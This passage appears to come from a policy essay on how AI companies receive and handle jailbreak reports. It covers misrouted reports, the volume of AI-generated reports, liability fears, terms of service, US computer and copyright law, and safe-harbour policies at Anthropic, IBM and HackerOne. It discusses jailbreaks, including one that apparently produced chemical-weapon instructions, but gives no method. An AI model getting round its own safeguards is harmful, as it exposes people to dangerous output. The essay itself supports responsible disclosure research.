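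The company that receives a report may also be unable to fix the problem. Many applications run on another company's model, and the user often cannot tell which. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward such reports to the model's developer or say publicly whose model they use. Otherwise, a customer who jailbreaks a travel company's assistant may report the problem to people who do not control the model and have no obligation to tell its developer.

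Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, argues that an email address is not enough and that researchers need a secure system where they can report anonymously, continue the conversation and follow progress. Bugcrowd sells such systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Barton-Cooper and Rivasseau both used email and had trouble.

### Volume

Companies also receive more reports than their staff can check, and AI has made this worse. A person with no security training can ask a model to find flaws in a product and send its answer to the company within minutes. *Policy Pulse* describes a 2026 investigation in which the security company Mandiant used AI agents to find more than 100 real critical flaws in two days. Mandiant's consultants reproduced each attack and removed duplicates before reporting anything, but many reporters leave that work to the recipient.

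Some projects and companies have responded to junk reports by tightening their rules or ending rewards. The team behind curl, a free data-transfer program used in many products, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), a paper on how measures against junk reports affect companies' profits, cites that decision, a HackerOne rule that limits who may report, and proposals to charge a deposit for each submission. Anthropic closes AI-written security reports that nobody has validated and requires a working demonstration.

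Jailbreak reports are harder to filter than reports of software flaws because jailbreaks are harder to reproduce and duplicates are harder to recognise. A triage team will soon fall behind if it treats every report as a possible emergency, but will eventually miss something serious if it assumes they are all duplicates.

A high volume of reports is a good reason for a company to take weeks over a minor one. It doesn't explain why a reporter gets no receipt, since software can send one with a tracking number. It also doesn't fully explain the silence after Barton-Cooper's email, because very few reports are likely to include apparent instructions for a chemical weapon. A company could prioritize such reports by asking a few questions at the start, such as whether the technique works on many requests and whether the output concerns mass-casualty weapons.

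### Fear of creating evidence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that legal risk is one reason companies leave jailbreak reports unacknowledged. They argue that a company has a "perverse incentive" to do so because a record of a model's risks could help victims sue for negligence.

OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and its testimony has been cited as evidence that companies worry about liability. OpenAI backed away from the bill after public criticism. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start, and its spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

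The testimony is good evidence that OpenAI wanted less exposure to lawsuits, but weak evidence about how any company treats reports. OpenAI was the only one of the three companies Rivasseau contacted that replied properly. Ignoring a report would also be a poor legal strategy, because victims' lawyers can demand the email even if nobody answered it, and a jury would probably think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that investigated.

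Fear of liability may more plausibly discourage a company from opening a channel for jailbreak reports, which would mean it receives fewer warnings. It may also discourage staff from writing down how dangerous they think a reported jailbreak is, which would make it harder for them to agree on a fix and for outsiders to check their judgement later. Nobody has published internal documents showing that fear of liability caused either, so the explanation remains a reasonable suspicion.

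Lawmakers could weaken companies' incentive to avoid keeping records by requiring them to log and answer serious reports, because a company with no record would then face a penalty. Limiting liability alone, as SB 3444 would have done, might make companies less afraid to keep records, but it would also give them less reason to fix the problems they recorded.

### Usage rules and the law

Researchers take a legal risk both when they look for a jailbreak and when they report it. Providers' terms of service generally forbid attempts to get harmful output. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, says that leading companies' terms do not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. Companies can close violators' accounts and could take legal action against them.

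The more useful a jailbreak report is, the more risk it creates for the person who sends it. The prompts, model answers and dates that an engineer needs to reproduce the jailbreak would also help a lawyer prove that the sender broke the rules. The sender is probably more likely to lose their account than to face legal action, but for someone who studies models for a living, that can mean losing access to the models they study.

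More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour for independent testing of AI. That June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made a similar proposal to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws, and that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. Bugcrowd also says that researchers often stay silent or disclose flaws informally because they fear the consequences. These accounts are plausible, but people who decide not to report a flaw are difficult to count.

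The main US criminal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people do not violate it merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. Someone who types prompts into her own account therefore seems unlikely to face prosecution. The risk is higher if she creates accounts under false names after a ban, or if a jailbroken agent enters somebody else's system.

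The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers gives some further reassurance but may not cover work on jailbreaks. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI systems. A researcher looking for stolen customer data in a chatbot is clearly looking for a security flaw, but one testing whether it will explain how to make a poison may not be, at least by the definitions several AI companies use.

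Copyright law raises a similar problem. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. It is unclear whether a model's refusal or a safety classifier counts as such a lock. Good-faith security researchers have a temporary exemption, which the Copyright Office reviews every three years. In its 2024 review, the office declined to recommend a separate exemption for research on generative AI, partly because it thought AI companies' terms of service were the real obstacle.

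The next review is under way. According to *Policy Pulse*, petitions to renew or widen the current exemption were due on 24 August 2026, and renewal would keep the protection in place from 2027 to 2030. Renewal would not extend it to AI safety research, because any change in wording requires a new petition.

### Whether safe harbours cover jailbreaks

A company's own safe harbour is often the most direct protection for a researcher, since the company owns the system and wrote the terms the researcher may have broken. In Piao and colleagues' sample, 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent of the others. But a safe harbour may not cover testing that the same policy excludes.

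Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research that follows its disclosure policy, but it alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so it gives jailbreakers no clear protection. A cautious researcher or a university's lawyer will want clearer protection, even though it would be strange for Anthropic to sue someone for sending the kind of report it requests, and it may never intend to. Participants in its private biological bounty are better protected because they have permission for their tests.

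IBM (2025) takes a similar approach to security research in general. Its safe harbour covers good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", so a jailbreaker would have to persuade IBM that the finding was one. This is an unfortunate side effect of treating jailbreaks as content problems rather than security flaws. Companies made that distinction mainly to decide which team should handle a report and whether to pay for it, but it can also determine whether the person who sent it has legal protection.

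On 20 January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for research on AI systems that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Those that do promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. HackerOne says the protection covers "safety bypasses", which would include jailbreaks.

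HackerOne's wording improves on Anthropic's in two other ways. HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. If the two sides cannot agree, they should look to accepted practice.

But companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne turns on its older protection for conventional security research by default in new programmes. The field for the AI safe harbour was blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's public bounty on 7 May 2026, and also in its record of the company's closed disclosure programme. This probably means that Anthropic had not adopted it for those programmes, though the company could have done so since or given similar protection elsewhere. CyberScoop noted in January that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside testing,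 and neither company answered its request for comment.

A company that adopts the safe harbour does not have to accept jailbreak reports. HackerOne states that the safe harbour does not change a programme's scope, so a company can promise not to sue a jailbreaker and still close the report as out of scope. The promise also does not bind prosecutors, though the researcher could use it as evidence that the company had authorised the test.

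The protection is also limited to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts it for a customer chatbot that runs on another company's model, and a researcher jailbreaks the chatbot. The bank has promised not to sue her and to support her if someone else does, but the model's developer has made no such promise, and it may be the only company that can fix what she found.

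Governments could protect researchers more broadly than any one company can. Latvia's defence ministry consulted until 28 August 2026 on legal conditions for good-faith security research, but a law written for conventional flaws could leave it unclear whether jailbreak research is protected, as IBM's policy does. To avoid this, legislators would have to name the testing of a model's safeguards as protected research, as HackerOne has done, and say whether the protection covers researchers who report to a coordinator or a government before telling the provider.
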